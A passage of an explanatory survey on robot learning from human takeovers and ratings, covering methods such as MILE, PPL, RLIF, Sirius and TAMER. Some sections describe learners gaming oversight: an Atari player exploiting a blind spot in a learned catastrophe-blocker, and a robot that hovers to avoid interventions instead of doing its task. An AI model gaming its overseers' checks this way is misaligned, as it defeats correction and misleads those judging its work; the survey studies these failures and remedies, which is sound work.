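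However, training can shrink the gap either by making the policy rate the robot's expected action more highly or by changing the mental model so that it predicts a better action, and $J_1$ doesn't determine which is right. $J_2$ helps by tying the policy to what the supervisor actually did. In the experiments with a real robot, Korkmaz and Bıyık also showed each supervisor three runs of the initial policy beforehand and used the same runs to initialize the mental model, so the network and the person began with the same evidence about how the robot behaves.

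### Testing the model

Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE in simulation, on a lunar-landing game and three robot-arm tasks: opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. They used other policies in place of the human supervisor. After a single batch of 5 to 15 episodes, MILE matched or beat every other method on every task, including HG-DAgger and Luo and colleagues' method of penalising the step before a takeover. On the drawer and peg tasks they also retrained after every episode, and within ten rounds MILE matched the supervising policy's success rate, then overtook it.

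The simulated supervisor in these experiments used MILE's own formula to decide when to step in. The results therefore show how much a learner can gain when it is given the supervisor's rule, but not whether people follow that rule.

In a test on a real arm with a human supervisor, the robot had to put an octagonal block through the matching hole in a wooden box, using camera images and the position of its hand. Its initial policy, cloned from 120 demonstrations, couldn't do the task. The supervisor watched three attempts per round and took over with a game controller whenever they chose. After each round, the policy was updated. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds, or 12 supervised attempts, while the copying methods improved little.

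Ten people then supervised the same task so that Korkmaz and Bıyık could check the predictions directly. Participants intervened about 30% to 40% of the time, so a model that always predicts "no takeover" would be right 60% to 70% of the time. MILE predicted takeovers better than this majority guess and better than a neural network trained as a plain classifier on data from earlier rounds. The classifier had very little data to learn from, which is when a formula with the right general shape helps most. The study supports the comparison account, but it included no version without the mental model, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that model.

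### A cost that engineers set by hand

The worked example used $c = 1$, but in practice Korkmaz and Bıyık chose $c$ separately for each task, along with the width of the normal distribution, $\sigma$, which the formulas above fix at 1. They used $c = 3$ and $\sigma = 1$ for the lunar-landing game, $c = 70$ and $\sigma = 100$ for the real arm, and $c = 150$ and $\sigma = 200$ for the simulated button. They explain that log-probabilities have different scales in different tasks, so a single setting would give predictions that are too extreme.

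These numbers are hard to interpret as measures of effort. On the real arm, a supervisor whose own action is no better than the robot's would still intervene with probability $\Phi(-70/100)$, or 24%. In the lunar-landing game, the figure is about 0.1%. Supervisors of the two tasks are unlikely to differ so much in how readily they step in for no benefit. The constants seem to compensate for the scale of the networks' outputs as well as representing the effort of taking over, so an engineer would have to choose them again for a new task. Fixed constants also can't represent a supervisor who finds stepping in harder as a long shift goes on.

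Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge two other limitations. They assume that the supervisor has an accurate idea of what the robot will do, and their model makes each prediction from the current state alone, although people may wait to see whether a robot recovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that takeovers tend to follow a stretch of stalled progress.

Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tested a version of MILE on a larger human dataset of 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised an arm picking up and placing objects. This version learned two value functions instead of two policies. It predicted the time left before a takeover less accurately than a model trained on the assumption that the robot's behaviour steadily worsens beforehand. It was also significantly worse at inferring the intended goal when it had no training data from the person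 making the correction. Because the adaptation changed what MILE learns, these results are stronger evidence against its general structure than against the original method.

### Turning a takeover into a pair of actions

MILE has to estimate what the supervisor expected the robot to do, whereas other methods use the action the robot's policy would have chosen. While a person is steering, the computer can keep running the policy in the background and record its output for the same state. Each step of the takeover then yields a state $s$, a preferred action $a^+$ from the person and a rejected action $a^-$ from the robot.

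Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, doubt that treating interventions as comparisons works well on real robots. An engineer can ask a language model for two answers to the same question, but a robot can't undo an action and try another from the same state. Instead of forming pairs, they label the ten steps before each takeover as undesirable. Running the policy in the background partly solves the problem by supplying a second action for the same state, but the robot never carries out that action, so nobody sees where it would have led. Whether the person rejected that action also depends on what they thought the robot was about to do.

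Wang compared two ways of forming such pairs. One treats the whole corrected motion as better than the whole motion the robot had planned, which doesn't reveal which part the person objected to. The other matches the two motions at 30 points and makes a separate comparison at each. The pointwise comparisons were much better for working out the intended goal, with an average error of 0.07 compared with 0.70 (measured as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect answer).

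### Extending the pair into the future

In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (PPL), Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) address a problem that good supervision creates. A careful supervisor takes over before the robot enters dangerous states, so there is no record of what the robot should do if it later reaches them by itself.

In the driving task used to test PPL, the computer predicts where the car will be over the next ten steps, or one second, if it keeps repeating its current action. The screen shows this path as a row of dots. If the path leads to a crash, the person takes over. PPL then records that the person preferred their own action, $a_h$, to the robot's action, $a_n$, both in the current state and in each of the next $L$ states on the predicted path, where $L$ is called the *preference horizon*. Steering away from a parked car once therefore also produces comparisons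 for predicted states in which the robot is much closer to the parked car.

The policy $\pi_\theta$ learns from these pairs by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a^+,a^-)}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta \ln \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s) - \beta \ln \pi_\theta(a^- \mid s)\big)\Big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a_h)}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s)\big],$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The first term is the Bradley-Terry model again, with $\beta \ln \pi_\theta$ as the score of an action. The second is ordinary copying, and it uses only states in which the person really was in control. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Cai and colleagues used, the first term responds gently. A policy that finds both actions equally likely has a loss of 0.69 on a pair, and one that makes the person's action a hundred times as likely still has a loss of 0.49.

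The choice of $L$ is a compromise. If it is too short, the pairs cover few of the dangerous states. If it is too long, the labels become unreliable, because a gentle turn that would have avoided the parked car a second ago may no longer be enough. Cai and colleagues prove that, for small $\beta$ and under some mild assumptions, the robot's expected total reward falls short of the human's by at most an amount of order

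$$\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error left over from training. The term $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how far the recorded pairs differ from those the person would have given in the predicted states, and $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how far the states in the pairs differ from those the robot visits. A longer horizon reduces $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ but increases $\delta_{\text{pref}}$. In the driving task, performance was best at $L = 4$ and eventually got worse at longer horizons.

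Five students supervised the driving experiments in a simulator. After 10,000 training steps, PPL succeeded on 76% of test drives. The best alternative was PVP, an earlier method that builds comparisons between human and robot actions into a value function. It succeeded on 46%. People supplied 2,900 of the training steps with PPL and 4,900 with PVP. In further tests, neural networks replaced the human supervisors. PPL reached 80% success at wiping a table and 51% at fitting a nut over a peg, compared with 58% and 35% for PVP.

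In the driving experiments with a neural supervisor, PPL did better than the other methods even though all of them used the same takeover rule, based on the predicted path. Helping supervisors step in at the right time therefore can't explain PPL's advantage in those experiments.

Cai and colleagues also removed parts of the method in the driving task, again with a neural supervisor. The full version succeeded 81% of the time, copying alone 42%, and comparisons alone 4%. Success was 36% when the policy copied the person's action in the predicted states instead of comparing it with the robot's action, and 38% when random actions replaced the rejected ones. Copying the person's action in the predicted states does harm because that action is often wrong for a state several steps ahead. It may still be better than what the robot was going to do, which is all the comparison assumes.

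### Does the supervisor need to see the rejected action?

The PPL experiments were all in simulation. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar approach, called PHIL, on a real arm. The supervisor wears a headset that draws the robot's next 1.5 seconds of planned motion in the space around the arm. The display keeps updating while the supervisor is in control, so they can see what the robot would do and hand back control when the plan looks right. PHIL pairs each rejected plan with the motion the robot actually carried out from the same state. It doesn't extend these pairs to predicted states, so it avoids PPL's problem of applying an old correction to a new situation.

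The four tasks were picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot and putting a lemon in a drawer. With five episodes of corrections for each condition, PHIL averaged 70.3% success compared with HG-DAgger's 44.0% for one type of policy, and 76.9% compared with 57.8% for another type pretrained on a large scale. Only the PHIL supervisors had the preview in these comparisons. A further experiment with the first type of policy separated the effect of the preview from that of the training method. The table gives the average success over the four tasks.

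| Corrections | Copying (HG-DAgger) | Pairs (PHIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Without preview | 37% | 31% |
| With preview | 40% | 54% |
| Mixture of the two | 52% | 12% |

Pairs were better than copying only when every correction came from a supervisor who could see the robot's plan, as the comparison account predicts. Without the preview, the computer labels a plan as rejected although the supervisor never saw it and may have expected something else. But corrections without a preview also tend to start later and include more movements that undo a mistake, which could produce the same pattern. Each average combines 100 attempts, so small differences mean little, but the drop to 12% is far too large to be chance and is a serious warning for anyone who wants to add pairs from old takeover logs. Copying from the mixture did almost as well as PHIL at its best.

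*PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a preview isn't always necessary. The researchers recorded 50 episodes with takeovers for each of four tasks that involved plugging in a connector. People were in control for only two to five seconds per episode. For each stretch of human actions, the computer afterwards generated actions that the robot's policy might have taken from the same state. The researchers then trained a Bradley-Terry model on these pairs of human and generated actions to score actions. The robot's policy stayed fixed. It builds each action by gradually refining random noise, and at every stage the computer nudged the action towards a higher score.

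Success rose from 69% to 90.5%, while retraining the policy to copy the same human actions gave 84.5%. The advantage over copying was 12 more successes in 200 attempts, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The corrections were probably easier to interpret than those in the household tasks, because when a plug is a few millimetres out of line, there is little doubt about what the supervisor is objecting to. Tang and colleagues also trained the model to leave actions alone when they were close to those in expert demonstrations, which limits the damage a wrong comparison can do.

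### When the human's preference should stop counting

A takeover shows at most that the person's action seemed better than the robot's at the time. The person may be wrong, and in the recordings that Teegavarapu and colleagues analysed, interventions did not consistently raise the estimated value of the robot's state. The comparison can also become outdated as the robot learns. In the states where people had taken over, the policies the robots eventually learned chose actions at least as valuable as the human's. Often the robot had found another way to do the task, such as grasping an object from the other side. Continuing to train on the old comparisons would then push the robot away from a solution that works.

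Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, deal with this by learning a *preference gate*, a network that gives each state a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the human's preference should count there. The robot learns by reinforcement learning from a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so it also learns a value function, $Q$. For a state in which a person took over, the gate's target is

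$$\beta_{\text{target}}(s) = \sigma\big(Q(s, a_p) - Q(s, \tilde a)\big),$$

where $a_p$ is the action the person took and $\tilde a$ is an action drawn from the robot's *current* policy. If the robot has since learned something better, the difference becomes negative and the gate starts to close. The formula resembles MILE's, since both compare the value of a human action with that of a robot action. MILE uses the difference to explain why the person stepped in, whereas OHP-RL uses it to decide whether an old intervention is still worth learning from.

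The gate then weights a term in the policy's loss:

$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert \tilde a - a_p \rVert - \lVert \tilde a - a_w \rVert\big),$$

where $a_w$ is the action that the robot proposed at the time of the takeover. The term pulls the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one, and ordinary reinforcement learning continues alongside it.

The target stays between about 0.27 and 0.73, because rewards of 0 and 1 keep the values roughly between 0 and 1, so their difference can hardly exceed 1 in either direction. The target is still 0.5 when the robot's action has become as good as the human's. A second part of the training does more to close the gate. It again treats the absence of an intervention as a label, pushing the gate towards 0 in states from steps where nobody intervened. The gate therefore settles at a low value where the robot often passes without a takeover.

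Mo and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with a real robot arm and compared it with five alternatives. After training, the robot worked without help.

| Task | OHP-RL | Best alternative | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Pushing a ball | 70% | 46% | 26% |
| Moving a sandbag | 68% | 66% | 12% |

SILRI, which combines reinforcement learning with partial copying of the interventions, was the best alternative to OHP-RL on the ball and sandbag tasks. OHP-RL's advantage over SILRI is clear only on the ball task.

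Tests on the bell task help show which parts of the gate matter. Success fell to 76% when every state had the same weight of 0.5. It returned to 100% when the gate could still close in states without takeovers but had a constant target of 0.5 in states with them, although the robot took 3.0 seconds to press the bell instead of 2.4. Comparing values therefore made the robot faster but wasn't necessary for success, at least on the easiest of the three tasks. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning where people intervene.

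The strongest evidence for treating an intervention as a comparison comes from changing how people corrected the robot. In the normal sandbag experiment, they steered the arm to a state near the correct path. In a variation, they only moved it away from danger, to a safe region where it was no closer to finishing the task. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, but OHP-RL's fell only from 68% to 52%. Retreating to a safe place is a poor action to copy, although it is still better than what the robot was about to do.

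## Treating an intervention as a penalty on what came before it

When a supervisor only moves the arm out of danger, the robot learns little from their actions about how to finish the task, but their decision to step in still shows that something had gone wrong. Luo and colleagues build a method that treats this decision as the useful signal and doesn't assume that the actions that follow are any good. They argue that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. For example, a person who struggles to steer a peg into a tight hole with a 3D mouse can still see that the arm has jammed it.

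### One penalty per takeover

Their method, *reinforcement learning from intervention feedback* (RLIF), gives the step just before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other step 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on everything the robot and the person did. The person's actions get a reward of 0, and the policy doesn't have to reproduce them.

Under this reward, the value of a state is the negative of the expected number of future takeovers, with later ones counting for less. A penalty on one step therefore also lowers the value of the states that lead to it. Suppose a car is heading for a crash and the safety driver is certain to take over. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten decisions a second, the state three seconds before the penalised step has a value of $-0.99^{30}$, or about −0.74. If turning away at that point would prevent any takeover, turning has a value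 of 0, so training favours the turn.

### When the supervisor is supposed to step in

The penalties help only if takeovers tend to follow bad actions. For their theory and simulations, Luo and colleagues assume that

$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s, a^{\text{exp}}) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s, a^{\text{robot}}) + \delta, \\ 1 - \beta & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

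Here $a^{\text{exp}}$ is what the supervisor would do, $Q^{\text{ref}}$ is the value function they judge by, and $\delta$ is how much worse the robot's action can be before they object. In the simulations $\beta$ is 0.95. Like MILE, this rule compares two actions, and $\delta$ corresponds to MILE's cost of taking over. But MILE uses the same values to describe how a person acts and how they judge, whereas this rule can describe a supervisor who acts clumsily but has excellent judgement.

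The theory needs $\beta$ to be greater than 0.5. An acceptable action has an expected reward of $-(1-\beta)$ and an unacceptable one has $-\beta$, so with $\beta = 0.95$ the choice is between −0.05 and −0.95. False alarms do no lasting harm as long as they fall evenly on all acceptable behaviour. With enough data, the learned policy then satisfies

$$V^{*} - V^{\text{RLIF}} \;\leq\; \min\left\{V^{*} - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^{*} - V^{\text{exp}}\right\} + \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

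where $V^*$ is the value of the best possible policy, $V^{\text{exp}}$ that of the supervisor's own way of acting, and $V^{\text{ref}}$ that of the policy behind their judgement. The term $\epsilon$ measures how often the learned policy's actions differ from theirs. The matching bound for DAgger has only $V^{*} - V^{\text{exp}}$ in place of the minimum. On paper, then, the supervisor's skill limits DAgger, while the better of their skill and their judgement limits RLIF.

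The guarantee also requires that the supervisor would have no reason to interrupt either of those two policies. But a clumsy supervisor with good judgement would surely want to interrupt a robot as clumsy as themselves. The proof puts the learned policy's value within $\delta\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of both $V^{\text{ref}}$ and $V^{\text{exp}}$, so those two can differ by at most twice that amount. The guarantee therefore barely covers the case that motivates RLIF, which makes the experiments more important.

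### Supervisors who judge better than they act

In the simulations, policies of varying quality served as the supervisor, and a separate, much better value function determined when they intervened. The table gives the success rate for turning a pen in a robot hand, and the score as a percentage of a reference expert's for walking and hopping.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
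|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopping | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With the weakest walking supervisor, RLIF scored 103 when the takeovers followed the good value function and 19 when they came at random, so nearly all the benefit came from their timing. Timing hardly mattered with the strongest walking supervisor, probably because its takeovers added a lot of good walking to the data.

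The table makes the comparison with HG-DAgger look cleaner than it is. HG-DAgger's simulated supervisor intervened when its action differed from the robot's by more than a threshold, without using the good value function. Every method also started with demonstrations from a strong expert, ten for walking and fifty for each of the other tasks. The robot therefore had examples of good walking before it received any corrections, although cloning those demonstrations scored only 44.

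Luo and colleagues then made the supervisor's judgement worse. For the weakest walking supervisor, the score fell from 103 to 67 with a mediocre value function and to 34 with a poor one. RLIF therefore needs a supervisor with good judgement, even if that supervisor isn't a skilled operator.

On the real arm, a person decided when to step in, so those results don't depend on the assumed rule. The robot began with five imperfect demonstrations, and each attempt lasted at most five seconds. It learned to insert the peg in six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets and computation, and then succeeded in all 20 test attempts. It learned to unfold the cloth in seven rounds and succeeded in 95% of attempts. In a later study with four people supervising simulated robots, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that RLIF failed to learn within the steps available. Their own method instead rewards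 the steps of a takeover.

### Blocking a game player's worst moves

The idea of learning to avoid whatever makes a human intervene is older than RLIF. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) applied it to programs learning to play three Atari games. They defined certain events as catastrophes, such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. For about four and a half hours, a human watched every frame, replaced any action that was about to cause a catastrophe, and penalized the program. The researchers then trained a classifier, the *Blocker*, to imitate the human's decisions, and it replaced the human for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. They set its threshold to favor blocking harmless actions over missing catastrophes.

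For Pong, the human labelled roughly 20,000 observations, of which 120 were catastrophes. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, whereas players without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. The Pong version also worked on players it was not trained on, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder because the player could die in more varied ways, and dying at the right moment let it replay the first level and collect more points. An early Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the player learned to wait to be caught in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training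 labels, and the retrained Blocker cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. A model of human interventions can look reliable for a long time and then fail, because the policy it supervises keeps changing and may gain reward through the model's errors.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalties without blocking, which is closer to RLIF, and the catastrophes never stopped. In Pong, the trained player's probability of choosing a forbidden action kept swinging between one in a billion and three in ten. They attribute this to forgetting. A player that has learned to avoid a mistake no longer sees examples of it, and eventually has to make it again to relearn to avoid it. RLIF keeps all its old data for training, which should reduce this problem.

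Catastrophes also become scarcer as the player learns to avoid them, which makes examples harder to collect. At the start, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, but this later fell to about one in 100,000. At that rate, a person spending 0.8 seconds on each observation would need 110 days to collect 120 examples.

### Predicting where a person will stop the robot

Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *LaND*, used interventions to predict and plan. As their wheeled robot drove along pavements, a person followed with a remote control and switched off its autonomy (a *disengagement*) if it hit an obstacle or strayed into the street or a driveway. Six hours of driving covered 17.4 kilometres and gave 34,800 data points with 1,926 disengagements, or one every nine metres.

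A neural network takes the current camera image and a sequence of $H$ planned steering actions, and predicts the probability $\hat d$ of a disengagement at each step. Since disengagements are rare, half of each training batch consists of sequences that end in one. The robot considers thousands of possible action sequences and looks for the one with the lowest cost,

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \left( \hat d_{t+h} + \alpha \lVert a_{t+h} - g \rVert^2 \right),$$

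where $g$ is the direction in which it should be heading and $\alpha$ sets how much that matters. It carries out the first action and then plans again.

On 2.3 kilometres of new pavement, the robot averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements, compared with 13.4 metres for behavioural cloning and 2.0 metres for a reinforcement learning method trained on the same data, with a reward of −1 for a disengagement and 0 otherwise. RLIF uses almost the same reward, so the low figure shows how much performance depends on the learning algorithm. But Kahn and colleagues had to rebuild that method from existing code, and it learned from a fixed set of data, whereas RLIF collects new takeovers as the policy changes. In a separate test, further training on 1.3 kilometres of new pavement raised the average from 101.2 to 218.3 metres, measured on the same stretch.

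### Giving the lead-up no weight

A milder option is to leave the moments before a takeover out of the training data. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) do this in *Robot Learning on the Job* with Sirius, a system that still learns by copying. Sirius sorts every recorded step into four classes: the original demonstrations, human interventions, ordinary robot behaviour, and the 15 robot actions before each takeover. Fifteen actions last about two seconds, their operator's average reaction time.

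Each step's weight in training is $P^*(c)/P(c)$, where $P(c)$ is the share of the data in class $c$ and $P^*(c)$ is the share the engineer wants it to have. Interventions get a share of one half, the steps leading up to them get zero, demonstrations keep their natural share, and ordinary robot behaviour makes up the rest. The table gives a worked example using an invented log.

| Class | Share of the log | Share wanted | Weight |
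|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Interventions | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Lead-up to a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot behaviour | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

Sirius improved on the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots, which inserted gears and packed coffee pods. In simulation, treating the lead-up as ordinary robot behaviour lowered the success rate, which supports the view that those moments contain worse actions. The policy also did worse when the share of interventions was well above or below one half. As the policy improved over three rounds, people needed to control the robot less of the time. But each task had only one operator, so the two-second window may suit that person better than others.

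A weight of zero stops the policy from copying the lead-up to an intervention, but it doesn't teach the policy to avoid those states. Liu and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning method on the same data, with a reward of 1 for success, 0.25 for interventions and −0.25 for the lead-up. It did worse than Sirius. They suggest that values are hard to learn from such data because every recorded attempt eventually succeeds with the person's help.

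### Which moment to blame

RLIF penalises a single step, whereas Sirius discards two seconds. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) tested how precisely people time their interventions. Two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over ten frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. If a robot makes ten decisions a second, the same person could easily put RLIF's penalty on a different step when watching the same failure again.

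Averaging over many takeovers should smooth out some of this, but consistent delays are harder to correct. RLIF did poorly on a real robot inserting a USB plug, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that takeovers were late or inaccurate because the operator's view was partly blocked. Their method learns the range of returns an action might lead to, not only the average, and prefers actions whose bad outcomes are mild. In a simulated box-arranging task where people chose when to intervene, it succeeded 94% of the time and beat RLIF by 44%.

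*Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over several steps before the takeover and weakens it for earlier steps, which are less certain to be at fault. The person's first moments in control, while they are still adjusting to the robot's position, are also unreliable evidence. In a whiteboard-erasing task, *ROVE* (2026) achieved 50% success with the penalty at the start of the takeover and 65% with it placed after this adjustment, with other settings equal.

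### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

RLIF's rewards are all −1 or 0, so no attempt can earn more than 0. An arm that inserts the peg without help earns 0, and so does one that holds the peg above the hole until time runs out, if the supervisor leaves it alone. Suppose the robot succeeds in 80% of its attempts and causes one takeover in each of the others. The table below shows the expected total rewards, ignoring discounting, and its last column adds a reward of 10 when the robot succeeds by itself.

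| Behaviour | Penalty only | Penalty and success reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to insert the peg | −0.2 | 7.8 |
| Hovers, and the supervisor waits | 0 | 0 |
| Hovers, and the supervisor takes over | −1 | −1 |

If the reward consists only of penalties for interventions and the supervisor is patient, the robot earns a higher reward by hovering than by attempting the task. Training would then push it towards hovering, and the number of takeovers would fall to zero, which an engineer could easily mistake for success.

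In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) produced this failure in a lunar-landing game. Their simulated supervisor stopped the craft only if it descended too quickly near the ground, and RLIF learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground. The supervisor only pressed an emergency stop, whereas a human at the controls could have landed the craft and added those actions to the data. But RLIF would have given the landing a reward of 0 too, so the reward would not have favoured landing over hovering.

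They describe the problem using the set of policies that cause the fewest interventions. If the supervisor steps in at every departure from the best action, that set contains one policy, and avoiding interventions is the same as doing the task. If the supervisor objects to only one action in one state, the set is very large, and within it RLIF behaves as if every outcome had a reward of zero. When Pronovost and colleagues varied how large a mistake the simulated supervisor tolerated, RLIF did well with a strict supervisor and worse with more lenient ones.

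The intervention rule that Luo and colleagues assume can itself be lenient in this way. In practice they used a relative version, in which the supervisor objects if the robot's action is worth less than 97% of their own. Suppose the task's true reward is 1 for inserting the peg. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering for one step delays that reward and reduces its value by 1%, which isn't enough to trigger a takeover. The rule applies to each action separately, without adding up the delays, so the arm could hover indefinitely. The theoretical bound allows for this too. If the robot never acts as the supervisor would, the bound's last term with $\delta = 0.01$ is $0.01 \times 1/0.01 = 1$, the entire value of the task.

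Real supervisors may tolerate less hovering than this rule allows. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to take over when progress stalls, which would move a hovering arm from the second row of the table to the third. This protection depends on somebody noticing the stall, and a robot that does nothing is easy to overlook in a large fleet.

A robot's design can also rule out doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues state that a robot that learns to avoid disengagements will perform the desired task. This was nearly true in their experiments, because the network controlled only the steering and couldn't stop the robot, and the task was mostly to stay on the pavement. They set $\alpha$, the weight on the term for the desired direction, to 0 because the test routes had no junctions. At a junction, every safe turning would have looked equally good without that term.

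Pronovost and colleagues instead keep the robot close to a policy that already attempts the task, such as one cloned from demonstrations. Their method, RIFT, penalises interventions and also penalises departures from that earlier policy $\pi_0$. At each step the robot in effect receives

$$-\phi(s,a) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(s) \,\Vert\, \pi_0(s)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the probability of an intervention, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's choices differ from the old one's, and $\omega$ sets how much that counts. In the lunar-landing game, RIFT learned to land. It also coped with delayed interventions, which made RLIF worse. But it can only be as purposeful as the policy it starts from. When that policy had learned from intervention penalties alone and succeeded nearly half the time, RIFT barely improved it. All these supervisors were simulated, so it remains open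 how much real people's takeovers leave undecided.

The most direct remedy is to reward success. Saunders and colleagues kept the games' own scores, so their agents were rewarded for more than avoiding catastrophes. Zhang and colleagues give 10 for success and −1 for the step before a takeover. On real robots they also subtract 0.05 for each of the other steps, to discourage hovering. This gives up part of RLIF's appeal, because the system now needs a way to recognise success. In their real-robot tasks, a classifier trained on 20 demonstrations did this.

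The penalty must still be small enough, compared with the reward, that trying is better than hovering. With 10 for success, −1 for a takeover and no penalty for time, this holds unless more than 91% of attempts end in a takeover. A policy that is just starting to learn could well need takeovers that often. *Res-HIL* therefore applies the penalty only to a limited number of takeovers in each attempt, and adds a penalty for attempts that fail. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) reports that larger penalties made a simulated running robot safer but reduced the reward it earned for its actual task.

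## Treating feedback as a comment on the robot's current behaviour

RLIF gives a supervisor's takeover the same penalty on the first day of training as on the last, and it trains on takeovers from both days. This makes sense if the supervisor would judge the same action in the same state the same way on both days. But a supervisor who watches the robot improve may start to object to behaviour they used to accept or even praise.

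Researchers call a judgement *policy-independent* if it depends only on the state and the action, and *policy-dependent* if it also depends on how the robot usually behaves. Most of the evidence about which kind of judgement people give comes from ratings, which are simpler than takeovers. In these studies, a person called the *trainer* watches a robot or simulated character and rates its actions as they happen, for example with buttons for "good" and "bad".

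### Predicting the trainer's ratings

*TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox and Stone, 2008) fits a model $\hat H(s,a)$ to such ratings to predict the rating the trainer would give to action $a$ in state $s$. After each rating $h$, training adjusts the model to reduce the error $h - \hat H(s,a)$. The robot then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. If the trainer gives no rating, the model stays unchanged, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left.

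TAMER considers only the next rating, whereas reinforcement learning would also add up future ones. Adding them up can discourage a robot from finishing its task. Wang (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, describes a friendly trainer who gives a robot a large reward for moving towards a flag and a small punishment for moving away. If these are worth +2 and −1, a robot can gain 1 point per cycle indefinitely by stepping back and forth, so it has little incentive to reach the flag. A robot that picks the action with the better rating walks to the flag.

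Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when rating it, so the rating is a direct label on the action. Learning from the ratings is then an ordinary prediction problem. As with RLIF, the trainer needn't be able to perform the task well, and the fitted model can keep choosing actions after the trainer leaves.

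In the original test, TAMER cleared about 66 lines of Tetris by its third game. Most of the methods it was compared with, which learned without a trainer, were still playing at random at that point, but the best of them cleared over 586,000 lines after thousands of games.

Knox and Stone themselves doubted that ratings stay the same. In 2008 they called human reward a moving target, because trainers expect more as performance improves, and they recommended learning methods that give recent ratings more weight. A year later they noted that they had not tested this idea. TAMER can adapt to rising standards by gradually giving old ratings less weight, but its model has no input describing the robot's current behaviour.

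### The same step from three different dogs

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested the idea by having people recruited online train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing two green ones. Wang, who worked on the study, describes the grid as two cells high and five wide, with the green cells on the direct route to the goal.

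A "bad" dog walked straight through the green cells. A "good" dog took the shortest route around them. An "alright" dog also avoided them but first took an unnecessary step to the left, away from the goal. Before training began, participants learned which kind of dog they had and saw an example of its behaviour. They then rated every step on a slider from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats), with 0 meaning "do nothing".

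Each participant trained the dog for three episodes, but their ratings had no effect on its behaviour, which the experimenters had programmed in advance. The experimenters randomly assigned each participant a dog that was bad, alright or good in the first two episodes. In the third, every dog took the alright route, so its first step was the same for everyone. The experimenters compared participants' ratings of that step.

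| Dog's behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | $Z = 1.71$, $p < 0.05$ |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | $Z = -3.15$, $p < 0.01$ |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | $Z = -2.33$, $p < 0.05$ |

The tests in the last column are Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which check whether a group's ratings tend to lie on one side of zero. They were one-sided for the bad and good dogs and two-sided for the alright dog. A Kruskal-Wallis test found a difference among the three groups ($p < 0.01$). In pairwise Mann-Whitney tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, the group with the formerly bad dog differed from both others ($p < 0.01$), but the other two did not differ from each other.

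The three groups gave clearly different ratings, which suggests that ratings didn't depend only on the state and the action. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but fatigue could also explain that. It can't easily explain why one group praised a step that the others punished. The evidence that the first group's ratings were positive, not just higher than the others', is weaker, because $Z = 1.71$ would not be significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test.

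### Ratings as advantage

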